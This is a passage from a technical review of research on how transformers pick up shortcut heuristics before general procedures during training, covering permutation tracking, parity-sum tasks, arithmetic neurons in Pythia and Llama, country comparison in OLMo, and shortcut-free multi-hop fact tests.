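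The model went through three stages, which Ye and colleagues call memorisation, in-distribution generalisation and cross-distribution generalisation. It first memorised the training questions and could answer hardly any new ones. It then learned to answer new questions that combined facts it had already used in other two-step questions. Much later, it could also answer questions whose first step relied on one of the 2,000 isolated facts.

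Memorisation has a ceiling too, roughly the share of test questions that were in the training data. If 30% of a test came from the training set, the model would score about 30% in the first stage without combining any facts. Ye and colleagues avoided this by testing on new questions.

Even in the last stage, the model failed when the second step relied on an isolated fact. In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues chose some facts that the model knew and never used them in the second step of a training question. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step, even if it had used them in the first step of other questions. In the example, the model might know the mother's birthplace and be able to work out who the mother is, but still fail to answer the question, which a model using a systematic procedure could answer.

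Ye and colleagues call the model's success with isolated facts in the first step "illusory". A transformer reads from left to right, so "X's mother" produces the same internal state whether or not the question goes on to ask for a birthplace. Training on single facts therefore also shapes the first half of a two-step question, while the second step lacks this overlap and requires separate training. "Illusory" seems too strong, because the model does answer questions it has not seen before, and does so through the bridge entity. But its success relies on the overlap at the start of the question, so it doesn't show that the model can use any fact in any position.

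The model's activations could also be misleading during the memorisation stage. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge entity from them 92% of the time, even though the model could not yet answer new questions. When they used activation patching to insert the bridge entity's representation into another question, the answer almost never changed to match. Patching began to change the answer as expected only once the model could generalise.

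Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, broke a learning curve into separate skills. They used puzzles in which eight stones sit at the corners of a cube and each potion turns a stone into one of its neighbours. Potions come in three pairs, one for each axis of the cube. In one version, a transformer with about 2 million parameters sees what two of the pairs do and has to work out what the third does. The right answer is always on the face opposite the starting stone.

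Accuracy is then the product of three probabilities: that the answer is one of the eight stones in the puzzle, that such an answer is on the correct face, and that an answer on the correct face is the right stone. A model that has learned only to choose from the eight stones scores 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 12.5%. The model learned this skill first. Saha and colleagues found that it then learned to pick the right stone on the correct face before it had learned which face was correct.

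The cause was a shortcut. Each stone has a reward value, and the values follow a fixed pattern around the cube. For example, all three neighbours of the stone worth +15 are worth +1. The reward narrows the answer to three candidates for two of the eight starting stones and to four candidates for the other six. If each starting stone is equally common and the model guesses evenly among the candidates, its expected score is

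(2/8 × 1/3) + (6/8 × 1/4) ≈ 27%

Early in training, the model's accuracy within these candidates was indeed about 1/3 and 1/4. Its accuracy at choosing the correct face dipped while its choice of stone improved, because two of a stone's three neighbours are on the wrong face. A designer who tracked only accuracy at choosing the face might have thought that training was going wrong.

Saha and colleagues designed the task so that a model could reach 100% only by learning the structure of the cube. The design worked, but a shortcut could still reach about 27%. A task can therefore prevent heuristics from earning a perfect score and still allow one that produces a plateau earlier in training.

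In another version, the model saw only the combined effects of several potions and had to infer the effect of one. Its score stayed at 12.5% for a long time, and longer still when the sequences contained more potions. When it instead saw each potion's effect and had to combine them, sequences of two to five potions took about equally long to learn. The number of steps alone therefore doesn't determine how long a plateau lasts. Saha and colleagues analysed only runs that reached nearly perfect accuracy, so their results don't show how often a model gets stuck permanently.

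### An early result with real text

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, carried out a similar experiment on questions about English passages, making two versions of each item. In one dataset, the harder version of a "who" question came with a passage that named several people, so the model had to recognise that the passage paraphrased the question. In the easier version, they removed the sentences naming the other people, so a model could pick the only person left.

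BERT and BiDAF were trained on mixtures of two versions of the questions, one with a shortcut and a harder one without. In every mixture, scores on the shortcut questions rose much faster at the start. When 10% of the training questions had a shortcut, BiDAF's gap between the two versions peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as it improved on the harder questions. When 90% had one, the gap remained wide. BiDAF's final score on the harder questions was 69% after training without any shortcut questions and 55% after training with 90% shortcut questions.

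An early gap in the order of learning doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, because a model that is starting to match paraphrases but still makes mistakes would also do better when there are fewer names to confuse. The effect of the training mixture is more convincing, because Lai and colleagues changed only the share of shortcut questions. BERT had already been pretrained, so its results concern learning a new task rather than checkpoints from pretraining.

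### From small models to pretraining

These experiments show that a transformer can spend thousands of training steps on a heuristic with a predictable score and then replace it with a procedure. We can't infer from them how often this happens in a large language model or how long the heuristic lasts. Liao and Liang's results varied widely with the amount of repetition in the data and with one attention setting, and a pretraining run differs from their experiments in many more ways.

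Plateaus would also be harder to see in a large model's benchmark scores. Suppose a benchmark contains ten equally common types of question, and the model jumps from 1/3 to full marks on each type at a different time. The overall score then rises in ten steps of less than 7 points each, which could easily look like steady improvement. A researcher would have to score each type separately to find the plateaus, and know which heuristic applies to which type to interpret them.

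Liao and Liang argue that their point about coextensive rules applies to models of any size, although a larger and more varied body of text changes which rules are coextensive. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, expect facts to interact differently in large language models, which have much richer knowledge, and offer their findings as preliminary guidance.

Some direct evidence links small models to large ones. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* reports that small transformers often have an interpretable partial solution during a plateau. At the same time, their outputs become repetitive and their internal representations of different tokens become nearly identical. Both side effects also appear early in the pretraining of OLMo and Pythia, another family of open models. But finding repetitive output in a large model doesn't show whether that model also has a partial solution.

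## Experiments on what becomes of the heuristic later in training

Once a model has learned a heuristic, further training may replace it, leave it in place or build it into a larger mechanism. Which of these happens affects how to interpret checkpoint scores, because a heuristic matters much less if it is about to disappear. In several controlled experiments, researchers trained models long enough to observe the outcome, and the results differed.

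### Parity as part of the final mechanism

Permutation tracking resembles the shell game, in which a player watches cups being shuffled and has to say where an object ends up. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC:

| Step | Rearrangement | New order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the first two | BAC |
| 2 | Move the first to the end | ACB |
| 3 | Swap the last two | ABC |
| 4 | Swap the first and last | CBA |

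Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of 100 such rearrangements of three or five objects. Most runs started from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model pretrained on ordinary text. The model had to give the order after every step, but its input contained only the rearrangements, so it had to track the order in its internal activations.

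The models learned one of two mechanisms. In the associative algorithm, the model merges neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, which is the exact shortcut that Liu and colleagues had shown to be possible. In the example, steps 1 and 2 together swap the last two objects, and steps 3 and 4 together move the first object to the end. Applying these two merged steps to ABC gives ACB and then CBA, as before.

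The parity-associative algorithm begins by ruling out half of the possible orders. A rearrangement is odd if it takes an odd number of two-object swaps and even otherwise. Steps 1, 3 and 4 each take one swap and step 2 takes two, so three of the rearrangements are odd. The final order must therefore be odd too, which leaves ACB, BAC and CBA. Counting odd steps is easy for a transformer because their order doesn't matter. The model then uses merging to find which of the three is correct.

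A model that used only the parity could be right at most 1/3 of the time with three objects and 1/60 of the time with five. The parity stage is still visible inside fully trained three-object models of the parity type. Li and colleagues trained probes on successive layers of these models, and the probes gave the correct order a probability of about 1/3 at around the second layer and did better in later layers. Some attention heads in these models focused almost entirely on the odd rearrangements, and the researchers found no such heads in models of the other type. They caution that this evidence is consistent with the two algorithms but does not establish every detail of the computation.

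Models that end up with the parity-associative algorithm first learn the parity for all 100 steps and only then learn the exact order. In the other models, both kinds of accuracy improve together, and training usually converges faster and to a lower loss. A researcher can therefore tell early in training which mechanism a model will end up with by looking at its wrong answers. If they mostly have the right parity, even late in the sequence, the model is learning the parity-associative algorithm. Li and colleagues sorted their models this way after 10,000 training steps.

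Models that are learning different algorithms can get the same score. In one experiment, five GPT-2 models were trained on the first 10 steps of each sequence, then on 25, 50 and 100. After the second stage, all five were perfect on 25 steps, but only the two that were learning the associative algorithm could already handle 50. The other three were learning the parity heuristic. More generally, accuracy stayed near 100% up to some length and then dropped steeply, and the drop tended to come at shorter lengths in models that used parity. Their parity predictions stayed accurate on longer sequences than their predictions of the exact order did, so the weakness was in the computation that remained after the heuristic.

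In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li says that models that use a heuristic early in training will "start to build these tricks into their mechanisms", which fits the learning curves. The comparison of sequence lengths is weaker evidence that the heuristic causes the later failures, because the researchers did not assign the models to the two groups, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

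The researchers could, however, steer a model towards one mechanism. Models first trained to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have tended to learn the associative one. To steer models towards the associative algorithm, the researchers trained new models to predict the next word in generated documents. The "words" were rearrangements, some of them more common in one topic than in another. All of these models then learned the associative algorithm, whereas documents of random rearrangements had no such effect. Without steering, about half of the GPT-2 models learned each mechanism, and changing only the order of the training data could change which one a model learned. Model size had little influence on this.

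### When the second phase never comes

Some models never get past parity. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained four-layer transformers with about 3 million parameters on similar tasks. With four objects there are 24 possible orders, 12 of each parity. After five million updates, about 67 times as many as in a standard run, one model could reliably give the exact order for only the first nine steps. From step 17 to step 100, it got the parity right 99.7% of the time. In those cases it picked the right order only 8.3% of the time, or 1/12, as expected from guessing among the 12 orders with that parity.

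They also proved that this is nearly the best a model can do if it ignores the order of the steps. If every rearrangement is equally likely at each step, the highest possible accuracy after *t* steps lies between

1/*f* and 1/*f* + (1 − 1/*f*) × √((*t* + 3)/2^(*t*+1))

where *f* is the number of orders with the same parity. For *f* = 12 and *t* = 17, the upper limit is about 9.1%, and it falls towards 8.3% as the sequence gets longer. Shuffling the earlier steps barely changed the predictions of models in this state, so they do seem to ignore the order.

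The loss is still high at this point, but two sequences with the same parity can have different right answers, and their gradients then push the weights in different directions. Zhang and Li measured the combined push from such examples at step 40. Across nine transformers, it was only 0.8% to 3.3% of what it would have been if all the gradients had pointed the same way. This cancellation may be why the models get stuck, but altering the gradients did not extend the stretch the models could track exactly, and the researchers leave the cause open.

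Depth may explain part of the contrast with Li and colleagues. A model that merges rearrangements in pairs, one round per layer, can cover only 16 steps with four layers. Recurrent networks, which read one input at a time and update a running memory, do not have this limit. Zhang and Li trained recurrent networks with about the same number of parameters on five objects, using only even rearrangements so that parity carried no information. Six of these networks first learned where two of the five objects were, which left three possible orders, and their accuracy paused at about 1/3. All six later tracked the exact order almost perfectly.

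### When more heuristic-friendly data helps

Chou and Hoang, in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, studied a heuristic that is sometimes wrong, unlike parity, which narrows down the answer without ever being wrong. Their transformers see five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and have to tell whether the sum is odd or even. The heuristic is to check only whether the largest number is odd or even. For 3, 8, 14, 5 and 2, the sum is 32 and the largest number is 14. Both are even, so this is an agreement item. Changing the 2 to a 1 makes the sum odd while the largest number stays even, so this is a conflict item.

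Chou and Hoang varied the share of agreement items in the training data and trained 30 models with different random seeds in each setting. They tested every model on 2,048 conflict items after each 100 passes through the training data, and counted it as having generalised if it ever got all of them right:

| Agreement items in training | 1 layer, 1 head | 1 layer, 2 heads | 2 layers, 1 head | 2 layers, 2 heads |
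|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 3% | 53% | 77% |

Balanced data, where the heuristic is right 50% of the time and so no better than chance, was the safest choice for the smallest models. When 90% of the training items were agreement items, these models became nearly perfect on agreement items, but none ever got more than 3% of the conflict items right. The two-layer models showed the opposite pattern, and the larger of the two designs generalised only when the heuristic was useful.

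When agreement items made up 90% of the training data, the two-layer models also started with the heuristic. Their accuracy on conflict items fell towards zero. In the models that generalised, it later rose to 100% while accuracy on agreement items stayed high. The rise began after anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes. On a test with the same mix as the training data, a model that generalised would plateau at 90%, the highest score possible with the heuristic alone, before reaching 100%.

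Chou and Hoang's explanation is gradient saturation. On a question with two possible answers, the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the model's output has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer. If a model follows the heuristic with 90% confidence, the gradient is 0.1 for an agreement item and 0.9 for a conflict item, nine times as large. In their account, the heuristic becomes so reliable on agreement items that these add little to the gradient, and the conflict items dominate training. A second layer lets the model develop the procedure while the first still holds the heuristic. With balanced data, neither group of items dominates.

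By the same arithmetic, a ratio of nine to one isn't enough to dislodge a heuristic, because there are also nine times as many agreement items. The total pushes are equal (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9), and the model can stay where it is. The smallest models, which never generalised at this setting, ended with a measured ratio of 8.8. The ratio averaged 16.8 in the two-layer, two-head models, but that was also measured at the end of training, when most of them had already learned the procedure. The high ratio could therefore be a result of the change rather than its cause. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational and leave direct interventions to future work.

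Another of their tasks fits the account less well. The model must give the remainder when the sum is divided by three, and the heuristic is to use the remainder of the first number. Among two-layer, two-head models, 90% generalised when the heuristic was right for half of the training items, and none did when it was right for a third, which is the chance rate. But 93% generalised when it was right for only 15%. At that rate, the first number alone can predict the answer at most 42.5% of the time, so it is hard to see which examples would saturate.

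Another possible explanation, which Chou and Hoang did not test, is that the heuristic helps by teaching the model to compute remainders, which the procedure also requires. Any correlation between one number's remainder and the answer, in either direction, gives the model partial credit for learning remainders. Balanced data removes that partial credit.

Neither explanation accounts for all the results. When the numbers ran only from 0 to 10, all ten two-layer, two-head models generalised even on balanced data. When the task was the remainder of the sum and the heuristic used the largest number, the best setting was a one-layer model, at 50%, and no two-layer setting exceeded 27%. Imbalance had an effect in all four main tasks, but a second layer did not help in all of them.

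### Perfect scores that did not last

The results in the table come from runs with a weight decay of 0.1. When Chou and Hoang raised it to 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head models trained on 90% agreement items still reached 100% on the conflict items. But 15 of those 21 later fell back almost to the level of the heuristic, and only six kept the ability. The success rate is therefore 70% if a model only has to reach a perfect score once, and 20% if it has to keep it.

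An ordinary benchmark would understate the loss. If nine in ten test items were agreement items, a complete return to the heuristic would lower the overall score from 100% to 90%, but it would lower accuracy on conflict items from 100% to zero. A team that tested only the last checkpoint would also not know that an earlier one had solved the task.

This also happened in settings other than stronger weight decay. A one-layer model trained with weaker weight decay reached 99.95% on conflict items, just short of counting as a success, and then collapsed to 3%. One of Zhang and Li's recurrent networks reached about 99% accuracy, became unstable and finished at 9%.

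Weight decay is a possible cause of the late collapse, since it favours rules that work with small weights and the heuristic may be such a rule. The evidence from research on grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, is mixed. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes a similar late collapse that varies with weight decay. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), however, some weight decay reduced the eventual drop in test accuracy in a simple network. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) produced a loss of generalisation differently, by continuing to train a successful network on a small subset of its data. How far accuracy fell depended on the size of the subset, not on the strength of the weight decay.

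### A heuristic that survives contrary evidence

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of addition and subtraction, which it had to solve without writing out any steps. A short chain might be:

*a* = 7 − 5, *b* = *a* + 9, *c* = *b* + 6

The value of *c* is 17. A model can get this by combining the numbers with their signs as written, 7 − 5 + 9 + 6, without working out *a* or *b*. If the middle premise is *b* = 9 − *a* instead, the signs of the 7 and the 5 have to flip, so the right answer becomes 13, but the heuristic still gives 17. Items in which a variable is subtracted are therefore conflict items for it.

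When the premises always came in the order of the calculation, the model learned to work through them. It was trained on chains of up to five steps, and it scored 100% on new chains of those lengths, 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven. Activation patching showed that each intermediate result fed into the next. When the researchers prevented the model from attending to anything before the current premise, its accuracy fell to zero.

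When they shuffled the premises in the training data, accuracy on five-step problems dropped to about 40%. The breakdown by item type is more informative:

| Variables subtracted in a five-step problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90–92% |
| One | 9–20% |
| Two or more | 2–5% |

Each step after the first had a 25% chance of subtracting a variable, so 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of five-step problems contained no such step. That is roughly the highest score a model could get by just stringing numbers together, and the model scored only a little above it. On three-step problems the limit is 56% and the model scored 81% to 87%, so for short chains it had learned something beyond the heuristic.

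To check whether subtracting a variable is simply harder for any method, Lin and colleagues gave the same kind of problems to the model trained on ordered premises. Its accuracy hardly changed with the number of subtracted variables. They also used patching on a larger pretrained GPT-2 and found that when no variable was subtracted, information passed directly from the numbers to the answer, and the variable names had no effect.

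Lin and colleagues tried to train the heuristic away. Pretraining and many more training problems each raised accuracy a lot, but it still fell when all four possible steps subtracted a variable. On these hardest items, a model trained on 500,000 different five-step patterns scored 44% to 47%, and a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 40% to 69%. The researchers count these results as failures to escape the heuristic. That seems too harsh, since guessing among the 23 possible answers would give about 4%, and stringing the numbers together should do little better. These models may have learned a procedure that works only some of the time.

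The pattern also appeared in large models from 2024 when they had to answer immediately. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when both possible steps subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on these three-step ones, so the number of steps was a poor measure of difficulty.

Lin and colleagues analysed the heuristic only at the end of training. Their experiment shows that training can finish with a heuristic in place, but it does not show when the heuristic appeared.

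### What seems to decide the outcome

Conflict items in the training data should help to remove a heuristic, but their proportion does not reliably predict whether they will. With 10% conflict items, 77% of Chou and Hoang's largest models found the procedure at least once. In Lin and colleagues' data, about 68% of the five-step problems contradicted the heuristic, and the model trained from scratch still relied on it.

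The more important factor is probably how hard the procedure is for the particular network to learn. Lin and colleagues' model could carry out five steps when the premises were in order, but when they were shuffled, it also had to find the right one at each step. In Zhang and Li's experiments, recurrent networks often got past the stage where transformers of the same size stopped. This also depended on the learning rate. At a higher rate, three of the recurrent networks never got above about 4% on the task that the others solved.

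A heuristic is also more likely to last if the later procedure can use it. Parity remains useful for tracking the exact order, so training doesn't favor removing it. A heuristic and a procedure can also exist side by side. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) reports a model that kept an early heuristic throughout training and overrode it only when it would give the wrong answer. Simplicity bias can help explain why such a heuristic comes first, but it doesn't predict whether the finished model will still contain it.

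Much of the variation remains unexplained. Chou and Hoang's 30 two-layer, two-head models had the same design and mix of data, but only 23 learned the procedure. A developer who trains a large model usually has only one run to examine, and these experiments give little basis for predicting from an early checkpoint whether the model will learn such a procedure. The error patterns that Li and colleagues used are an exception, but using them requires knowing the heuristic in advance.

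## Arithmetic and two-step facts in the checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo

Nobody deliberately puts heuristics in an ordinary language model's training text, so researchers have to find out which rules the model uses. They can do this at many points in the training of Pythia and OLMo because the developers released the checkpoints and the training text.

### Many small rules for one subtraction

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied in most detail, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt, where the later layers produce the answer. Probes could read the answer accurately only at that position, and only from about the middle of the network onwards.

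The researchers then looked at single neurons in these layers. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. A typical one responds to a numerical pattern and raises the scores of the answers that fit. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the result has a certain digit in a certain place, when it leaves a certain remainder when divided by a certain number, or when the two numbers in the problem are equal. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

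The model gives the answer with the highest total score. A simplified example with three equally strong rules shows how this can work:

| Rule | 148 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Last digit is 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Each rule fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all three. Some of the rules also need much less than the full calculation. A rough estimate places the result between 150 and 180, and the last digits of 226 and 68 show that it ends in 8.

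Ablation supported this account. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. It didn't fall further partly because other heuristics still contributed to the right answer. Switching off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

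For numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions and 84% of multiplications right. On average, the problems it gets wrong have more relevant neurons than those it gets right, but the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer is slightly weaker. The errors therefore don't seem to come from having too few relevant neurons.

### The same rules from step 23,000 to the end

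To see how the heuristics develop, Nikankin and colleagues analysed 13 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, a model from 2023. The checkpoints were 10,000 steps apart, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000.

The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons shared with the finished model accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to accuracy. The rest came from heuristics that later stopped contributing.

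The researchers also checked whether some other mechanism had produced the correct answers early in training. At each checkpoint, they took 50 correctly answered prompts for each of the four operations and switched off neurons whose heuristics applied to the prompt. With 25 neurons per layer switched off, accuracy fell almost to zero at every checkpoint. If a separate mechanism had been producing many of the answers, some of them should have stayed correct.

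In the experiments with a known heuristic, the score often stayed at the maximum a single rule could reach until a procedure replaced that rule. A growing collection of rules has no such fixed limit, because each new neuron can help the model solve a few more problems. The score could therefore rise smoothly without the model ever learning a procedure. This is an inference from the mechanism, since Nikankin and colleagues did not study the shape of the learning curve.

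The analysis starts at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with what the researchers considered good arithmetic performance. It therefore misses the period in which the ability first appeared, when a different mechanism could have appeared and disappeared. Even the finished Pythia model got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It scored 75% on division, but the researchers ignored remainders, so half of the division problems had the answer 0 and always answering 0 would have scored 50%. The ablations used only correct answers, so they show how the model solved the problems it got right, but on most operations it got most problems wrong. A model this weak at arithmetic is poor evidence about whether a stronger one would go on to learn a procedure.

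### Whether many heuristics amount to a procedure

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. But a large enough collection of simple rules can be an exact method. The remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 1,000, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, and subtraction works on each remainder separately:

| Divide by | 226 leaves | 68 leaves | Difference | 158 leaves |
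|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 | −3, or 4 after adding 7 | 4 |
| 11 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 13 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A network that handled all three remainders without error would get every subtraction with a result in this range right. Its individual neurons would still look like heuristics, and the patterns that Nikankin and colleagues searched for include remainders for these three divisors. So a model whose neurons each follow a simple rule may still have a procedure, depending on whether the neurons together solve every problem. In Llama3-8B they don't, and some neurons fail to respond to problems that fit their pattern.

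If a collection of rules covers every case, answers alone can't show whether a model is using those rules or a general procedure. A model could in principle get all 90,601 additions of two numbers from 0 to 300 right either way. Larger numbers are a better test. Llama3-8B treats a number up to about 1,000 as a single token and splits longer ones. Column subtraction works on numbers of any length, but a neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps with 226,431 − 68,905 only if the model can apply it to one part of the number at a time and handle the borrowing between parts. Adding a second operation is another test, because the model then has to use the first result in the next calculation.

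Errors on small numbers may also help show which method a model uses. A model that used the column method but sometimes failed to borrow would make its mistakes on problems that involve borrowing. A model that relied on a collection of rules, some of them unreliable, could fail on one problem and succeed on another with the same structure.

Other researchers have found more order among the neurons. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports a structured process in which separate groups of neurons produce the different digits of the result. It reports this across a wide range of models and several ways of splitting numbers into tokens. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts the heuristic account with work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who propose that models place numbers along a helix and add them much like moving a clock hand.

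These accounts overlap despite their different names. For example, a signal that repeats every ten numbers carries the same information as a rule about the last digit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found signals that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 20 numbers in a Llama model doing addition, and similar patterns when the model worked with hours, months and weekdays. This suggests that the model uses the same mechanism across tasks, as we would expect if it had learned a procedure. However, such probes don't show that the model relies on these signals.

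The way a model splits numbers into tokens may also affect which method it learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) studied models trained only on addition. When some sums took several tokens, the models had to solve a remainder problem for each token, which led to circular representations of numbers. When each sum was a single token, several strategies were possible, and the representation depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. Nikankin and colleagues studied only the single-token case and caution that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

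### Which country is larger?

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tested whether OLMo 2, an earlier family than OLMo 3, could tell which of two countries is larger. Answering properly takes two steps, recalling both areas and then comparing them, whereas subtracting one number from another takes one. They found that the larger OLMo 2 models changed their method during pretraining.

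One heuristic for this task is to choose the country that appears more often in the training text. This often works because larger countries tend to get more mentions. France and Brazil are a conflict item, since Brazil is much larger but France appears about three times as often. Another heuristic is to always choose the first country in the question, or always the last. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, so a model that used only position would score exactly 50%.

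At 26 checkpoints of each model, Chan and colleagues fitted a simple statistical formula that predicted the model's choices from the countries' frequencies, their order in the question and their true areas. They then removed each factor in turn and measured how much worse the predictions became. By this measure, frequency mattered briefly at the start of training, and position mattered next. The true areas became important after about 400 billion tokens in the 32-billion-parameter model and about a trillion in the 13-billion-parameter model, but never in the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models.

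| Training so far | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Accuracy, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint (5 or 9 billion tokens) | 65.1% | 56.4% |
| 101 billion tokens | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| 999 billion tokens | 62.3% | 79.8% |
| Last checkpoint (3.9 or 5 trillion tokens) | 64.7% | 84.5% |

The smaller model's final score was almost the same as its starting score. Chan and colleagues' analysis suggests that it switched from using frequency to using position and never learned the task. But position alone would give 50%, so something else must have contributed to the final 64.7%. The model may still have been using frequency, or it may have known some of the areas. It is hard to distinguish these explanations with the researchers' measure because area and frequency are correlated, so when one is left out of the formula, the other partly takes its place.

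Asking for the *smaller* country helps to separate a preference for common names from partial knowledge of the answers, since the more common name is then usually wrong. Chan and colleagues did this with the 32-billion-parameter model on nine kinds of comparison, such as people's birth years and films' box-office takings. At the first checkpoint, name frequency was the strongest influence in 15 of the 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value. The researchers take this as a sign that the early rule reflects name frequency rather than partial knowledge.

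The position stage was just as visible in some tasks. After 84 billion tokens of training, the researchers asked the model which of two people was born more recently, putting each pair in both orders. For 72.5% of the pairs, the model chose the person named second both times.

To test what causes these stages, Chan and colleagues trained small models (163 million parameters) on ordinary text mixed with sentences that made the comparison correctly. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the text or less, the models stayed with the position heuristic. At 0.1% they went through all three stages, and at 1% they went straight from frequency to the real comparison. When the researchers selected text that mentioned every country about equally often, the frequency stage weakened and the models learned the comparison sooner. These results are good evidence that the training text shapes the stages,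 though selecting the text may also have changed its topics. The researchers could not run these experiments on the larger models.

An early preference for common names also fits Michaelov and colleagues' finding that models' word predictions match the frequencies of single words before those of longer sequences. They studied 1,418 checkpoints from transformers and two other kinds of network. Early in training, three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probability a checkpoint gave to a word: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close it is in meaning to the words before it. The share later fell, most of all in the largest models, but in most models it never dropped below half after the first few dozen steps.

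After the five-word stage, scores mostly rose on five benchmarks that test skills such as grammar, answering simple science questions and predicting the last word of a passage. None of them mainly tests multi-step reasoning, so the rise doesn't show how a checkpoint would answer multi-step questions.

### Two-step facts without the shortcut

Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The two-step method is to recall her birth year, 1984 (the bridge entity), and then recall that the United States hosted that year's Games. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" often appear in the same text, and a model can learn to connect the two without going through 1984.

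Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test called SOCRATES to remove this shortcut. They searched 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose first entity and answer appeared together in any of them. They also dropped questions in which the first entity's name reveals the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" does when the bridge entity is its country.

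Other safeguards depend on the model. A model might guess "United States" just because it is a common answer to questions about countries, so the researchers repeated each question with "the person" in place of the name and excluded it if the model still answered correctly. They also excluded cases in which the model wrote out the bridge entity before answering. The final score is the share of correct answers among the remaining questions for which the model knows both single facts.

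On similar questions without these precautions, scores were about three times as high on average. The best of 41 models available in 2024 scored 8.4% on SOCRATES. GPT-4o was right 84.5% of the time when the bridge entity was a country but only 5.7% when it was a year. Most of the questions have a year as the bridge entity, so a mix with more country questions would have given a much higher overall score. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it scored 92.8%.

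For most models, the 4.8 billion documents are a stand-in for the real training data, but with OLMo 7B, Yang and colleagues could search the actual training sequences. They tested 557 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, and kept only questions that the model could not guess at any checkpoint and whose first entity and answer never appeared together in any sequence. For 110 of these questions, the model knew each single fact at some point in training. It also answered the two-step question correctly at some point for 13 of the 110 (12%), and for 12 of those 13 it had learned both single facts first.

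One would expect that order if the model was combining the facts. But Yang and colleagues say that 13 successes are too few for quantitative analysis. Being right "at some point" in 557 tests is also a lenient standard. If a model had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a lucky answer at each checkpoint, it would get a given question right at least once about 43% of the time. If the model had learned the single facts early, most of the lucky answers would also come after them. Excluding guessable questions makes luck less likely but doesn't rule it out.

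The threefold difference comes from finished models. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on intermediate checkpoints, so their study does not show how much the shortcut inflates a checkpoint's score on an ordinary test.

### Practice at combining facts

Yang and colleagues suggest that models may do well with countries because their training text more often combines facts about countries. Karmim, Marti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested how much such exposure matters. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch, rather than using public checkpoints, on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The biographies stated single facts about everyone. For one group, the pretraining text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The researchers then trained the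 models to answer two-step questions about three-quarters of this group and tested them on the remaining quarter and on people outside the group.

In the most successful of nine versions, the model correctly answered 83% of two-step questions about the remaining quarter but 1% of those about the outsiders. It answered 83% of one-step questions about the outsiders correctly. When the pretraining text contained no combined facts, the two-step scores were 8% for the remaining quarter and 1% for the outsiders.

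Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if its pretraining data included combined facts about that person. But the 83% may overstate the model's ability to combine facts. The combined statements in pretraining also covered the people in the test, so the model may have recalled some answers it had already seen. This would be the shortcut that Yang and colleagues' filter removes. Another result is consistent with recall. Combined statements that left out the friend's name, which made them closely resemble the test questions, raised the score to 62% by themselves, while statements that included the name left it at 8%.

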